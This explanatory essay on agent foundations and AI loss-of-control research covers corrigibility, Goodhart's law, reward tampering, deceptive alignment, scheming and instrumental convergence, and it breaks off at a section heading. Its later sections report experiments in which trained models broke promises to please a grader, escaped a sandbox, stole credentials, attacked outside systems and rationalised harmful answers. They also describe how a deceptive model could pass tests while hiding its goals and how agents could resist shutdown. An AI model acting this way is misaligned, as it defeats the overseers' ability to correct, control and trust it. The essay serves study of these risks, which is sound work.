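# The agent foundations writings on losing control of AI, and why many thinkers reached the same worry

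## What is the agent foundations corpus, and what does it mean by losing control?

Agent foundations is a branch of theoretical AI research on what an agent is, what a very capable one would do, and whether its makers could still correct it once it was running. The name comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, whose researchers published their programme in 2014. They worry that if people build machines much smarter than themselves without understanding agents much better than anyone does now, they will lose control of those machines, perhaps permanently. Their literature consists of technical reports, mathematical papers and long forum posts.

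An *agent*, in this literature, is a system that chooses actions according to what it expects them to bring about, such as a chess program that looks ahead and picks the most promising move. An idealised agent usually has a *utility function*, which assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Actions rarely have certain results, so the agent calculates an action's *expected utility* by multiplying each outcome's number by the probability that the action leads to it, then adding up the results.

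Suppose a delivery robot scores an on-time parcel at 10, a late parcel at 4 and a lost parcel at 0. The fast route has an 80% chance of delivering the parcel on time and a 20% chance of losing it, so its expected score is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. The slow route has a 50% chance of delivering it on time and a 50% chance of delivering it late, so its expected score is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7. An *expected utility maximiser*, an agent that always picks the action with the highest expected score, takes the fast route. If the designers had scored a lost parcel at −10, the fast route's expected score would be 6 and the robot would take the slow route. In both cases the robot ignores the risk of knocking over a pedestrian on the way, because the designers didn't include that outcome in the scoring.

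### The 2014 agenda

The field's founding document is a technical report by Soares and Fallenstein (2014), *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. It first appeared as "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests". According to an update in MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview*, the title was changed in 2016 to help readers distinguish this agenda from a machine learning agenda that MIRI planned to pursue in parallel.

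Soares and Fallenstein call a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. They divide the work of building one into three aims: making an agent that reliably pursues whatever goals it has, designing it to tolerate its makers' mistakes, and finding a way to give it beneficial goals.

Most of the report concerns reliability. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the difficulty with a 2002 experiment in which an evolutionary search program was set to produce an oscillator (a circuit that generates a regular signal). Its solution used the tracks on the circuit board as a makeshift radio, which picked up signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the parts that seemed relevant would never have produced that solution, so good behaviour in tests isn't enough. We also want to know why the system should behave well elsewhere, and they list four topics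 where that knowledge is missing.

- Realistic world-models. Standard theory puts the learner outside the world it learns about, whereas a real machine is a physical part of it. Goals raise a further problem. If a designer asks for diamond, defined by its atoms, and the machine comes to model the world in quantum physics, what in the new model counts as diamond?
- Decision theory. Choosing well means comparing what would happen under each action, yet a deterministic program only ever takes one. Put such a program into a prisoner's dilemma (a game where each player gains by betraying the other, and both do worse if both betray) against an exact copy of itself. Standard causal reasoning recommends betrayal, even though the copy will do the same and both will lose by it.
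- Logical uncertainty. Probability theory assumes a reasoner who knows every consequence of its beliefs. A real reasoner can have the full blueprint of a contraption and still not know which chute the ball will come out of.
- Vingean reflection, which takes its name from the writer Vernor Vinge. An agent that builds a smarter successor can't check all its moves in advance, since then the successor wouldn't be smarter. The tempting shortcut ("it reasons as I do, and my reasoning is sound") runs into theorems of Gödel's kind and leads to contradiction.

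The main problem in error tolerance is corrigibility, an agent's disposition to accept correction or shutdown without interfering. Soares and Fallenstein add the problem of designing an agent that leaves the world mostly alone. This is harder than it sounds, because the agent's memory is part of the physical world and its behaviour influences its programmers, who then influence everything else.

Work on value specification starts from the premise that nobody can write out human intentions in code, so the machine will have to learn them. If it is trained on scenes of happy people labeled "good", the simplest rule it could learn is that people value human-shaped things that look happy, and it might then build animatronic dolls. Soares and Fallenstein therefore want systems that identify distinctions their training data leave unresolved and ask about them. They also warn that understanding an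 intention doesn't create a motive to follow it. Humans, for example, know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction but still use contraceptives.

Soares and Fallenstein use chess to explain why theory is worth doing before there is anything to apply it to. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued, with some sophistication, that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, which is to build a tree of all possible continuations and search it backwards from the end. No machine can build the whole tree, but the description makes clear what a practical chess program is approximating. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar description for general intelligence. They conceded that engineers often build things first and understand them later, and that someone might reach superintelligence (a machine smarter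 than the best human minds in practically every field) with methods nobody quite understood. But they thought it unlikely that anyone could then align such a system.

The report devotes only a few sentences to arguing that control would fail, and it relies on two earlier writers. Stephen Omohundro claimed that more resources help with nearly any goal, and Nick Bostrom claimed that most goals would give a superintelligent agent reasons to deceive its operators.

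### Alexei and Emmy

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) reworked the 2014 problems around two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head and never needs to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. The world is too big for her to model accurately, and she is made of the same stuff as everything else in it, so she can alter herself, for better or worse.

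Theorists understand Alexei fairly well. AIXI, a mathematical ideal proposed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, is an agent of his type. It considers every environment a computer could simulate and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. But no computer could run AIXI, and any machine that someone builds will be in Emmy's position. Demski and Garrabrant see four areas where the theory fails for her.

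Decision theory is one of these, and their example is an agent choosing between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. The agent reasons by proof about a world that contains its own source code. It looks for a proof that taking the five pays better, and takes the five if it finds one. If there were such a proof, the agent would take the five. The statement "if I take the ten, I get nothing" would then be true, because in logic a false premise implies anything, and so the proof's conclusion would be true. Löb's theorem, a result about systems that reason about their own proofs, shows that such a proof does exist, so an agent that searches long enough will find it and take the five.

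The area called embedded world-models is about reasoning when the true world isn't among the hypotheses you can hold. Robust delegation is about making, or growing into, something smarter than yourself while keeping your goals intact. For the smarter agent, this is like helping a toddler whose wishes are inconsistent and who will seem to want almost anything if asked the right way. Robust delegation includes value learning and corrigibility. Subsystem alignment is the main addition to the 2014 list. If an agent creates a part to make money, that part may produce plans that make money and wreck everything else. Such parts can also arise by accident, when a search through many possible programs finds one with an aim of its own.

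Demski and Garrabrant compare their work to science and most safety research to engineering. They don't predict that a future AI will cause a disaster by being bad at counterfactuals, and they leave aside the long argument over whether AI developers need the insights they are after. In a footnote, they grant that evolution built human brains by brute force, without any such understanding. So a sceptic can accept that every puzzle in the paper is real and still doubt that the puzzles matter for safety.

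### The core and its neighbours

A larger literature around this core addresses the same questions. Omohundro's 2008 paper on "basic AI drives" and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) give the classic explanations of why agents with very different goals might all seek resources and resist shutdown. Alexander Turner and colleagues later proved theorems about when the best course of action tends to involve gaining power. Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley works on machines that are uncertain about what people want and have to learn it. Former students of Hutter, such as Jan Leike and Tom Everitt, studied idealised learners, including ones whose reward signal is corrupted. The philosopher Elliott Thornley studies which preferences would leave an agent willing to be switched off.

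The core agent foundations work overlaps with neighbouring work (Leike wrote one of his papers with two MIRI researchers), but the two are distinct. When members of the research programme list the works they mean to continue, they name technical results such as *Logical Induction*, *Tiling Agents* and *Corrigibility*, and nothing by Omohundro, Bostrom, Turner, Russell or Thornley. Most of the argument that capable agents would resist control is in the neighbouring work. The core mostly sets out what someone would have to understand to build an agent that doesn't resist. A reader could accept the argument about resistance without accepting the core's account of what needs to be understood, or the reverse.

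### From MIRI to Resolution

MIRI dates its interest in alignment to around 2003, when its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky stopped assuming that greater intelligence brings greater morality. It dates its focus on agent foundations to 2013. By 2024, it had changed course. MIRI's *June 2024 Newsletter* begins with its effort to explain why governments should shut down frontier AI development. MIRI also reported there that the Agent Foundations team would leave at the end of the month. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, no longer expected such work to yield significant results in time.

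The team's next home was Resolution, a nonprofit originally called Sequent. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* in June 2026 that researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Timaeus, an alignment theory startup, had founded it. Its founders want grounds for confidence in an AI system before anyone trains it to superintelligence. Resolution has announced a $160 million grant from the funder Coefficient Giving.

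After the name change, Gillen announced in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that Demski, Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat and Kaarel Hänni were also joining. The team wants new theory for understanding minds. Its current projects concern what concepts are, what makes trust between agents legitimate, and better foundations for game theory. Gillen thinks this work, like most AI safety work, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon, and ranks it below efforts to delay or stop the race.

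In 2014 Soares and Fallenstein chose their problems partly because they thought it unsafe to hand them to AI systems, since a machine with reasons to deceive you shouldn't design your protection against deception. Resolution's heavy investment in automated research is in some tension with that view, and Gillen gives the chance to speed up the work with AI as one reason for joining. The two positions are compatible if current systems are useful assistants and lack the motives that worried Soares and Fallenstein. Whether they lack those motives is an empirical question.

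### What the researchers say they do not understand

"We are confused about agency" is close to a motto in this community, and Demski and Garrabrant spell out the confusion in their closing list. They say nobody knows how an agent should think about a world larger than itself. Even if that were solved, nobody would know how the agent should work out the consequences of its actions, think about what it wants, or reliably act to get it.

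Not everyone in the field likes the motto. In the essay *We are confused about agency*, a researcher deep in agent foundations puts about 65% on "confused" being simply the wrong description. The researcher argues that economists, statisticians and game theorists already know a lot about agency, and that the subject may resemble biological life, which has some general principles and many particular mechanisms. The remaining open questions are more specific: what it would take for people to read what a learning machine knows, and what it means for one system to reliably allow another to correct it.

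Commenters defended the motto in several replies. One took the oddities in expected utility theory as clues to a much better theory, just as oddities in physics preceded Einstein. The essayist saw no reason to expect an elegant theory of agents with limited computing power. Another commenter pointed out that biologists before Darwin could also have listed plenty of knowledge while missing the central idea. I don't think anyone can settle this by reasoning alone, since it depends on whether an undiscovered theory exists. But the dispute is narrower than it looks, because the essayist agrees that "we are confused about AI alignment".

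### What people would lose

The worry behind all this work is loss of control, which in the plainest sense means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Writers on the subject agree on little beyond that. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that even those who discuss it at length seldom define control before describing its loss.

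Most of the collected definitions concern human control of an AI system. Somani and colleagues, for instance, describe human oversight failing to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Other definitions require the system to actively undermine human control. Stix and colleagues found no definition that anyone could act on, and they grade cases by how severe the loss is and how long it lasts. Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss that doesn't require any machine to break free, in which people gradually lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes as AI takes over functions in the economy, culture and the state.

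Chin and colleagues consider people to be in control when they can set plausibly attainable goals (ones that aren't a foregone conclusion) and reliably achieve them. In their example, a farmer has a great harvest but stays hungry, despite his influence over the land, because he can't cook. Control therefore depends on whose goals are at stake and at what level.

Two imaginary cases show how the definitions differ. In the first, an AI agent copies itself to an outside server, and staff find and delete the copy within the hour, before it affects anyone. Control failed briefly under the oversight definitions, but under Chin and colleagues' definition the company probably kept control of what it cares about. In the second, a town has come to depend on software for its food deliveries, and the software breaks down. The townspeople have lost control in Chin and colleagues' sense, even though no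 AI resisted anyone. Their definition exposes a gap in the usual argument, since writers often assume that losing control of an AI means losing control of the world and leave out the steps between. But the definition is also broad. Chin and colleagues say the potential for such losses has existed for a long time, so their definition can't by itself identify what is new about a machine that resists correction.

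In evasion, a system blocks people's attempts to correct it. Handover can happen without anyone trying to stop the system, as people let it make more and more of their decisions until they can't easily take them back.

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that handover can happen even with a system that does just what people intend. As people follow the system's recommendations, what they want changes and they consider fewer options. The system still matches their intentions at each step because it has helped to form them, and it needs no drive for power to do so. In the paper's simulations, simple learning agents shifted people's values drastically even when the agents' influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences.

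Those are toy models, and they show that the mechanism is possible without showing how strong it is among real people, who have friends and rivals and get bored. One could also object that a system which truly served people's intentions would protect their ability to choose. Mitelut and colleagues reply that designers must make this a separate goal, since otherwise the system can satisfy people by changing them. Their remedy has an awkward feature, though: they want AI systems increasingly to judge whether human agency is safe, which is itself a handover. (They call their proposed field "agency foundations". It concerns the agency of humans and is a different thing from agent foundations.)

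The agent foundations corpus is mainly about AI systems evading human control. Soares and Fallenstein worry about a system that acquires new hardware, alters its software and creates subagents until its programmers have only "dubious control" over it. Their remedy is an agent with no incentive to escape or deceive. People handing over control is mostly a side topic. Demski and Garrabrant come nearest to it with a machine that is meant to satisfy human preferences and finds a drug that makes people want nothing else, which gives it a reason to hand out the drug.

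## Why might an AI system end up pursuing the wrong goal?

The machine that hands out the drug has found a very effective way to satisfy a bad goal. It is probably capable of recognizing that nobody wanted this, but Soares and Fallenstein warn that understanding what people want doesn't give a machine the same goal. The usual argument for this is the *orthogonality thesis*.

### Intelligence and final goals

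Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) sets out the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with "more or less any final ...". A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. So a machine could be far better than any human at these and have counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay as its only final goal. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system can't hold a very complicated goal, and a highly intelligent system that strongly wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

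The main philosophical objection is that there may be objective moral facts that nobody can fully understand without wanting to act on them. A sufficiently intelligent machine would then work out that it ought not to harm people for the sake of a sand count, and it would stop. David Hume would have rejected this, since he thought that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire.

Bostrom's argument draws support from Hume's view that beliefs alone don't motivate, but doesn't depend on it. Even if some beliefs do motivate, he replies, the machine might have other desires strong enough to override them. It might plan very well but lack the faculty needed to grasp moral facts. Or it might work so differently from us that it has nothing like human beliefs or desires. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about his future pain in the normal way, except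 when the pain will fall on a Tuesday. Even if this man is irrational, he can still plan well.

The reply succeeds partly because it defines intelligence narrowly. Stuart Armstrong, who defends the thesis in *Arguing orthogonality published form*, prefers to speak of efficiency or instrumental rationality, because "intelligence" has too many connotations. A critic can still believe that real understanding includes moral understanding, but would then have to say that the sand-counter doesn't really understand anything, which wouldn't make its plans any less effective.

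The thesis also gives no probabilities. Bostrom notes that it concerns which combinations are logically possible, and that giving a superintelligent machine some particular goal might still be hard. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014) stresses that his answers to critics suppose only that a machine *could* have stable and overwhelming final goals. A sceptic can therefore accept the thesis and still expect real machines to have decent goals, provided that the methods used to build them reliably produce such goals. Anyone who disputes that has to examine those methods.

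### Flawed proxies

Designers can rarely measure what they want, so they measure a *proxy*, such as a test score or a customer's rating. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. The general version, *Goodhart's law*, says that a proxy tends to diverge from its target when someone optimises it hard. Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* distinguishes four mechanisms, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises.

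- Regressional. The proxy is the goal plus some error, so picking high scores also picks large errors. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, a basketball team drafts players on height alone. Some of the tall people it gets can't play.
- Extremal. The proxy tracks the goal over the ordinary range and stops tracking it further out. The tallest person alive may well have a medical condition that makes running difficult.
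- Causal. The proxy and the goal go together without the proxy causing the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the case of informative answers, which tend to be both long and good. A scoring model may learn to reward length, and the result is padding.
- Adversarial. Someone with other aims manipulates the proxy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* set this variant aside because its models were too weak for such strategies, and warned that its results might break down once models were strong enough.

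The regressional variant is simple to calculate. Suppose a designer has many candidate plans and a program that scores them. Each score is the plan's true value plus a random error. True values and errors are independent, and both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 point. A plan that scores 4 has an expected true value of 2, because the value and the error have the same distribution and so contribute equally to the score on average. In general, a plan that scores x has an expected true value of x/2. If the variances differ, the fraction is v/(v + e) instead of a half, where v is the variance of the true values and e is the variance of the errors.

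At worst, the designer will be disappointed, because a plan scoring 6 is still better on average than a plan scoring 4. The top scorer out of 10 plans has a true value of about 1.1, and the top scorer out of 10,000 has a true value of about 2.7, so searching harder still helps. A designer who knows how large the errors tend to be can also correct for them, which is why Demski and Garrabrant call this the variant that seems easiest to beat.

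The result is different when the errors have *heavy tails*, which means that extreme errors are rare but far more common than a bell curve predicts. A bug in the scoring program that adds a random bonus of up to 100 points to one plan in a thousand would roughly imitate this. Among 10 plans, the bug rarely matters, and the winner is still worth about 1.1. Among 10,000 plans, about ten get a bonus, and the winner is usually the plan with the biggest one. Its true value will be close to 0, hardly better than a plan picked at random, so the extra searching has made the outcome worse.

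*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same model, in which the measure equals the goal plus a discrepancy. It finds only a weak Goodhart effect when the discrepancy is normally distributed. If the discrepancy follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, then among the top-scoring options, a higher score goes with a *lower* true value.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied a standard safeguard used when training language models on a reward learned from people's judgements. Developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original model, usually measured by the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that the two models give to each output. If the errors in the reward have light tails, the penalty works, and the best policies gain arbitrarily high true value as developers relax it. If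 the errors have heavy tails, some policies get enormous reward while being no more useful than the original model. They can do this by giving a tiny probability to outputs with absurdly high scores, which raises the average reward a lot but barely increases the KL divergence.

Kwa and colleagues then measured the tails of actual reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error. The catastrophic case was therefore a theorem about possible systems, not a description of the ones they tested. They worry that future sources of reward could have heavy-tailed error, since heavy tails are common elsewhere.

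A proxy is safe under any amount of optimisation if no change in behaviour can raise its score while lowering the true value. This is a very strong condition. Skalse and colleagues proved, as *The Veto Variable* (2026) recounts, that if the agent can choose from all possible policies, including ones that randomise, a proxy that ranks policies differently from the true reward is safe only if one of the two is constant. Safe proxies do exist when the agent has only a limited set of policies, which is somewhat reassuring for people building narrow tools.

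### Control of the reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries things and the learning algorithm uses a number called the reward to measure how well each attempt went. The reward has to reach the agent through some physical channel, and Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an advanced agent would try to take over that channel.

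Suppose a supervisor inspects a room after a robot has cleaned it and types in a score as the robot's reward. The robot could conclude that its rewards depend on how clean the room is or on what number the supervisor types. Both explanations fit everything the robot has seen so far, but if the supervisor mistypes, only the second will fit. The typed number is what the robot receives, so no observation can refute the second explanation, as Cohen and colleagues argue. A robot that plans for reward then has a reason to gain access to the keyboard.

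The argument depends on strong assumptions about the agent. It must choose plans by the reward it predicts, using a learned model of where reward comes from. It must think of the keyboard explanation, have no strong built-in bias towards the cleanliness explanation, and be able to test one against the other easily. It also needs the means to intervene. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* points out that this fails for simple agents with restricted actions. The last assumption, as that article puts it, is that an advanced agent will probably beat a weaker player, in this case humans, at any game it is possible to win. The researchers' own article about the paper in The Decoder concludes that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival.

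Cohen and colleagues also discuss possible solutions and their concerns about each. The solutions include making the agent short-sighted, training it to imitate people, making it averse to risk, and having it infer people's goals from their behaviour. Another is quantilisation, in which the agent picks at random from the better actions instead of always taking the best one.

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alexander Turner argues that people misdescribe reinforcement learning when they talk about reward as something the agent sees and wants. In the methods he has in mind, reward changes the network so that whatever led to the reward becomes more likely in similar situations. He suggests calling it a "cognition-updater" because the word "reward" suggests a treat.

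Suppose a robot earns reward by putting trash in a bin. As it earns the reward, its network is running routines for dealing with trash and bins, so training strengthens those routines. If the robot later learns that a certain button delivers the reward, it would have no reason to press it, because nothing in its training has given it that aim. It might even avoid the button, because pressing it would retrain the robot to press buttons and leave the trash lying about.

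Turner argues that selecting agents that get a lot of reward doesn't necessarily produce agents that want reward, because training selects equally hard for pursuing anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in the room, training also favours agents that head for red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for reproductive success without producing animals that pursue it above all else.

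Turner uses "reward optimizer" narrowly, though, to mean a system that reliably prefers reward without the finished task to the finished task without reward. He agrees that AIXI would be one, and in 2023 he added a note that the essay addresses "model-free" policy-gradient methods, in which the agent doesn't plan with a model of its environment. The forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports the writer Gwern's reply that reward is the target for a broad range of learning algorithms. The two sides are largely describing different kinds of agent. Cohen and colleagues' agent compares plans by predicted reward, whereas Turner's acts on habits that past rewards formed.

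Language models don't fit neatly into either case. Turner wrote in 2022 that he hadn't yet analysed what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained language model. Such a model has already processed a lot of text about rewards, tests and graders. The thought "the grader will probably check for this" can therefore occur early in reinforcement learning, and if the answers that follow it score well, the mechanism Turner describes will strengthen it.

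### Goals that training instils by accident

Designers could write a perfect reward, prevent tampering with the channel that delivers it, and still get an AI system with the wrong goal, because training only tests behaviour in the situations that come up in training. Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this by training an agent to collect a coin that always lay at the end of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran to the end of the level as competently as before. This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent "retains its capabilities out-of-distribution yet pursues the wrong goal", as quoted in *The Veto Variable*. It also happens in language models. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), a model trained on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always A learned to choose answers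 by their position.

Those failures require only a bad habit. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, describes a more worrying possibility, close to the accidental subsystems in *Embedded Agency*. The network that training finds might run a search, generating options and ranking them against an objective stored inside it. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a *mesa-optimiser*. Because training rewards only the network's behaviour, its internal objective may differ from the one it was trained on.

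If a mesa-optimiser also understands that it is in training, and that training could alter its objective, it has a reason to behave well until training is over. Hubinger and colleagues call this *deceptive alignment*. Moving the coin is enough to expose a bad habit, but a deceptive system that recognises a test can pass it by behaving well. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) combined these ideas in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, arguing that systems trained like the leading models could learn both to deceive for the sake of reward and to hold misaligned goals that carry over to new situations.

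### Counting possible goals

Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* offers a counting argument about schemers, models that deceptively perform well in training so that they can pursue their own goals later. A model needs a fairly specific goal to score well without scheming, but almost any long-term goal would give it a reason to play along for now. There are therefore "more" schemers than non-schemers that score well, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

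Belrose and Pope, in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), reply with a parody about a network learning to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible sums, and the network in the experiment they cite trained on 992 of them. An enormous number of functions get those 992 right and nearly all the others wrong, and the share that get even half of the others right is too small for ordinary software to compute. By the counting argument, the network should fail on new sums, but networks like this one do generalise to them.

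On a different task, Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately found bad networks, which scored almost perfectly in training but did about as well as a coin flip on new data. Many were close to the network that ordinary training produced, which got 98.5% of the new data right. Training doesn't pick at random from all the networks that fit the data, and Belrose and Pope conclude that a large number of bad networks doesn't show that training is likely to produce one.

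Belrose and Pope also doubt that a machine has a separate component that could hold one goal or another. In their example of a hospital planner, a language model proposes many operation plans, and a classifier picks the one that looks least likely to end in a malpractice suit. If the planner searches through ever more plans, it will find ones that fool the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating, but it won't start blackmailing the hospital's administrator. This is still a Goodhart failure that leaves the patient untreated, but it doesn't involve scheming. Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

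Several commenters on the essay objected that the count should give more weight to functions that training finds easily. Simple functions correspond to many more settings of a network's parameters, so the weighted count correctly predicts that networks learn to add. One of them then argued that schemers are a special case, because a model able to scheme would give the right answers for now whatever its goal, so *every* goal fits the training data equally well.

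An opponent asked what the counting still contributes if the weights alone determine the conclusion. He pointed out that placing the coin randomly in just a couple of percent of training episodes had corrected the video-game agent, even though countless strange goals also fitted those episodes. The first commenter thought the coin agent was an unfair test because it was far too simple to scheme, but agreed that counting provides negligible evidence if other considerations already rule out scheming.

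*Counting arguments in AI safety* gives the usual form of the argument, in which the more numerous outcome is likelier "absent any strong reason" to expect the other. Belrose and Pope showed how much depends on that condition, since for ordinary tasks the record of trained networks is a very strong reason to expect the other outcome. But refuting an argument for scheming doesn't justify putting its probability at 0.1%, as they do. That much confidence would require knowing what training does to the aims of capable models.

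### Training experiments

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether training makes a model care what its grader thinks. This is hard to measure because, when the grader and the developers agree, a model that wants to please the grader behaves the same as one that wants to do what its developers intend. The team therefore trained two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks in which graders and developers want different things. One copy learned that graders reward finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership prizes honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Any difference in the copies' behavior then measures how far the model follows the grader.

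The models were snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from different points in its reinforcement learning, without safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then couldn't complete its coding task without it. The late snapshot broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%. On neutral questions of coding style, the grader's influence on the model also tended to grow during training, while the influence of other authorities changed much less.

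The growth varied across evaluations. Højmark and colleagues also suspect that the invented documents made honesty more salient in general, because both versions cut promise-breaking well below its original rate in the early snapshot. o3 is also an old model. Still, the difference between the two copies is hard to explain unless beliefs about the grader caused the behaviour.

Following the grader is a broader category than Turner's reward optimiser, since a model can do it without preferring reward to everything else. An example in the team's shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), is closer to what Turner doubted. A user asked a late snapshot of the model for a random odd number, and a stray block of data mentioned a grader that rewarded even ones. The model answered 4. The team chose that transcript as an illustration, so it doesn't show how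 often this happens.

In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) set out to produce this problem. They trained a model the size of Anthropic's Opus models on 80 real training environments that they knew were *hackable*, meaning that a model could score well by cheating. The model learned to cheat in training and then cheated in other settings too. In simulated security tests, it broke out of its sandbox (the isolated area where it was supposed to work), stole credentials, and attacked outside companies' systems to get an answer key, even after describing those systems as real. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function. The snapshot from before this training never launched an unauthorised attack, so the training is the likely cause.

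A language model here showed roughly the behaviour that Cohen and colleagues predicted for an idealised planner. But the researchers had chosen environments that rewarded cheating. Qi and colleagues consider the run a plausible proxy for one in which a developer makes no serious effort to prevent cheating, whereas real developers do try to prevent it.

The model also did not act like Carlsmith's schemer. It appeared aligned when there was no clear grader, and the team found no evidence of self-preservation or of any interest in reward beyond the current task. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* likewise describes current reward-seeking as an attempt to please the grader with no ulterior motive. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* cautions that motives close to reward-seeking may be just as plausible and carry different risks, so a model that looks like a reward-seeker may be pursuing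 something slightly different.

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested whether developers could protect a model by giving it good principles first. They trained a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, to follow a written constitution that included avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation, then rewarded it for breaking those rules. In hackable coding environments, the model without the constitution went from cheating on 3% of one set of impossible tasks to 38%, and the models with the constitution learned to cheat too. On short writing tasks that looked nothing like the training, the models with the constitution still cheated less than the model without it.

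In a separate run, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded models for answering harmful requests disguised as maths problems. Halfway through, the principled models answered 60% of these requests and the ordinary model answered 82%, but by the end the principled models had nearly caught up. They had also learned to write justifications for why the rules didn't apply, for instance because a shiv is "just a small weapon". They did this before 92% of their harmful answers, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

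## Why would almost any goal give an agent reason to keep power?

The fear of losing control of AI rests on a further claim called *instrumental convergence*, which holds that agents with very different final goals would have reason to pursue some of the same means. If this is right, even wrong goals that sound harmless and involve no hostility toward people, such as counting sand or pleasing a grader, could lead to conflict with them. A machine that only aims to count sand would have a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it couldn't keep counting if they did.

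### The informal argument

Omohundro gave the argument its classic form in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008). One of his examples is a superintelligent chess computer whose only goal is to play well. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, summarise what he expected it to do: improve itself, restate its goal as a utility function, protect that function and itself, and acquire more resources and power. Its makers programmed none of these drives, but the computer would still protect its power supply, because it would play worse chess without one.

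In 2012 Bostrom listed means that he expected many intelligent agents to share.

- Staying in operation. A robot can't fetch the coffee after someone has switched it off, so almost any task gives it a reason to keep running.
- Keeping its final goals. Suppose a machine wants as many paperclips as possible, and an engineer proposes to make it want as few as possible. The machine judges the proposal by the goal it has now, and by that goal the change is a disaster.
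- Thinking better. Sharper reasoning and more information help an agent pick actions that work, whatever it is trying to do.
- Better technology. With it, an agent gets more of what it wants from the same materials and energy.
- Resources. Money, energy and computing power are useful for almost any project, and an agent with an open-ended goal can always use more.

Bostrom argues that means such as keeping power raise an agent's chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His argument doesn't assume that these agents are hostile or afraid, or that they have a survival instinct.

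In a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Armstrong and colleagues assessed Omohundro's argument as a prediction. They found the weak version, that an AI system *could* end up with these drives, nearly certain to be true. Acting on any of these drives makes the machine better at its goal, and only unusual or specially designed goals would rule that out. The strong version, that a typical AI system very likely *would* have the drives, needs assumptions that Omohundro didn't establish.

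If a machine could have any motivation that a person can have, the argument should apply to people too. Yet plenty of people turn down powerful careers, and some deliberately avoid becoming more rational. Anyone who accepts the strong version of the argument has to hold either that superintelligent machines would differ from these people or that these people would develop the drives if they became superintelligent.

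Armstrong and colleagues also question whether the chess computer would turn itself into an expected utility maximiser. Omohundro relied on a theorem that any other way of making decisions leaves an agent open to exploitation. But people aren't utility maximisers, and although they sometimes make poor purchases, such as extended warranties, they don't usually let others exploit them repeatedly. A machine might also consider the change dangerous, because it could leave something it cares about out of its utility function, and a maximiser would sacrifice whatever was left out. Even an agent that wants resources is a threat only if it would sacrifice, say, human lives to get them. Armstrong and colleagues call it plausible but unproven that an agent would do so.

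They still thought AI designers should keep the argument in mind. Economists use supply and demand curves without believing that real buyers behave exactly like the ones in the model. A designer could use Omohundro's agent the same way, by explaining where a real system departs from it and whether the departure makes the system safer. They also noted that critics kept proposing easy fixes that turned out to have flaws. That is some evidence that the problem is hard to fix, but it is little help in estimating how often the drives would appear.

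### A model with four outcomes

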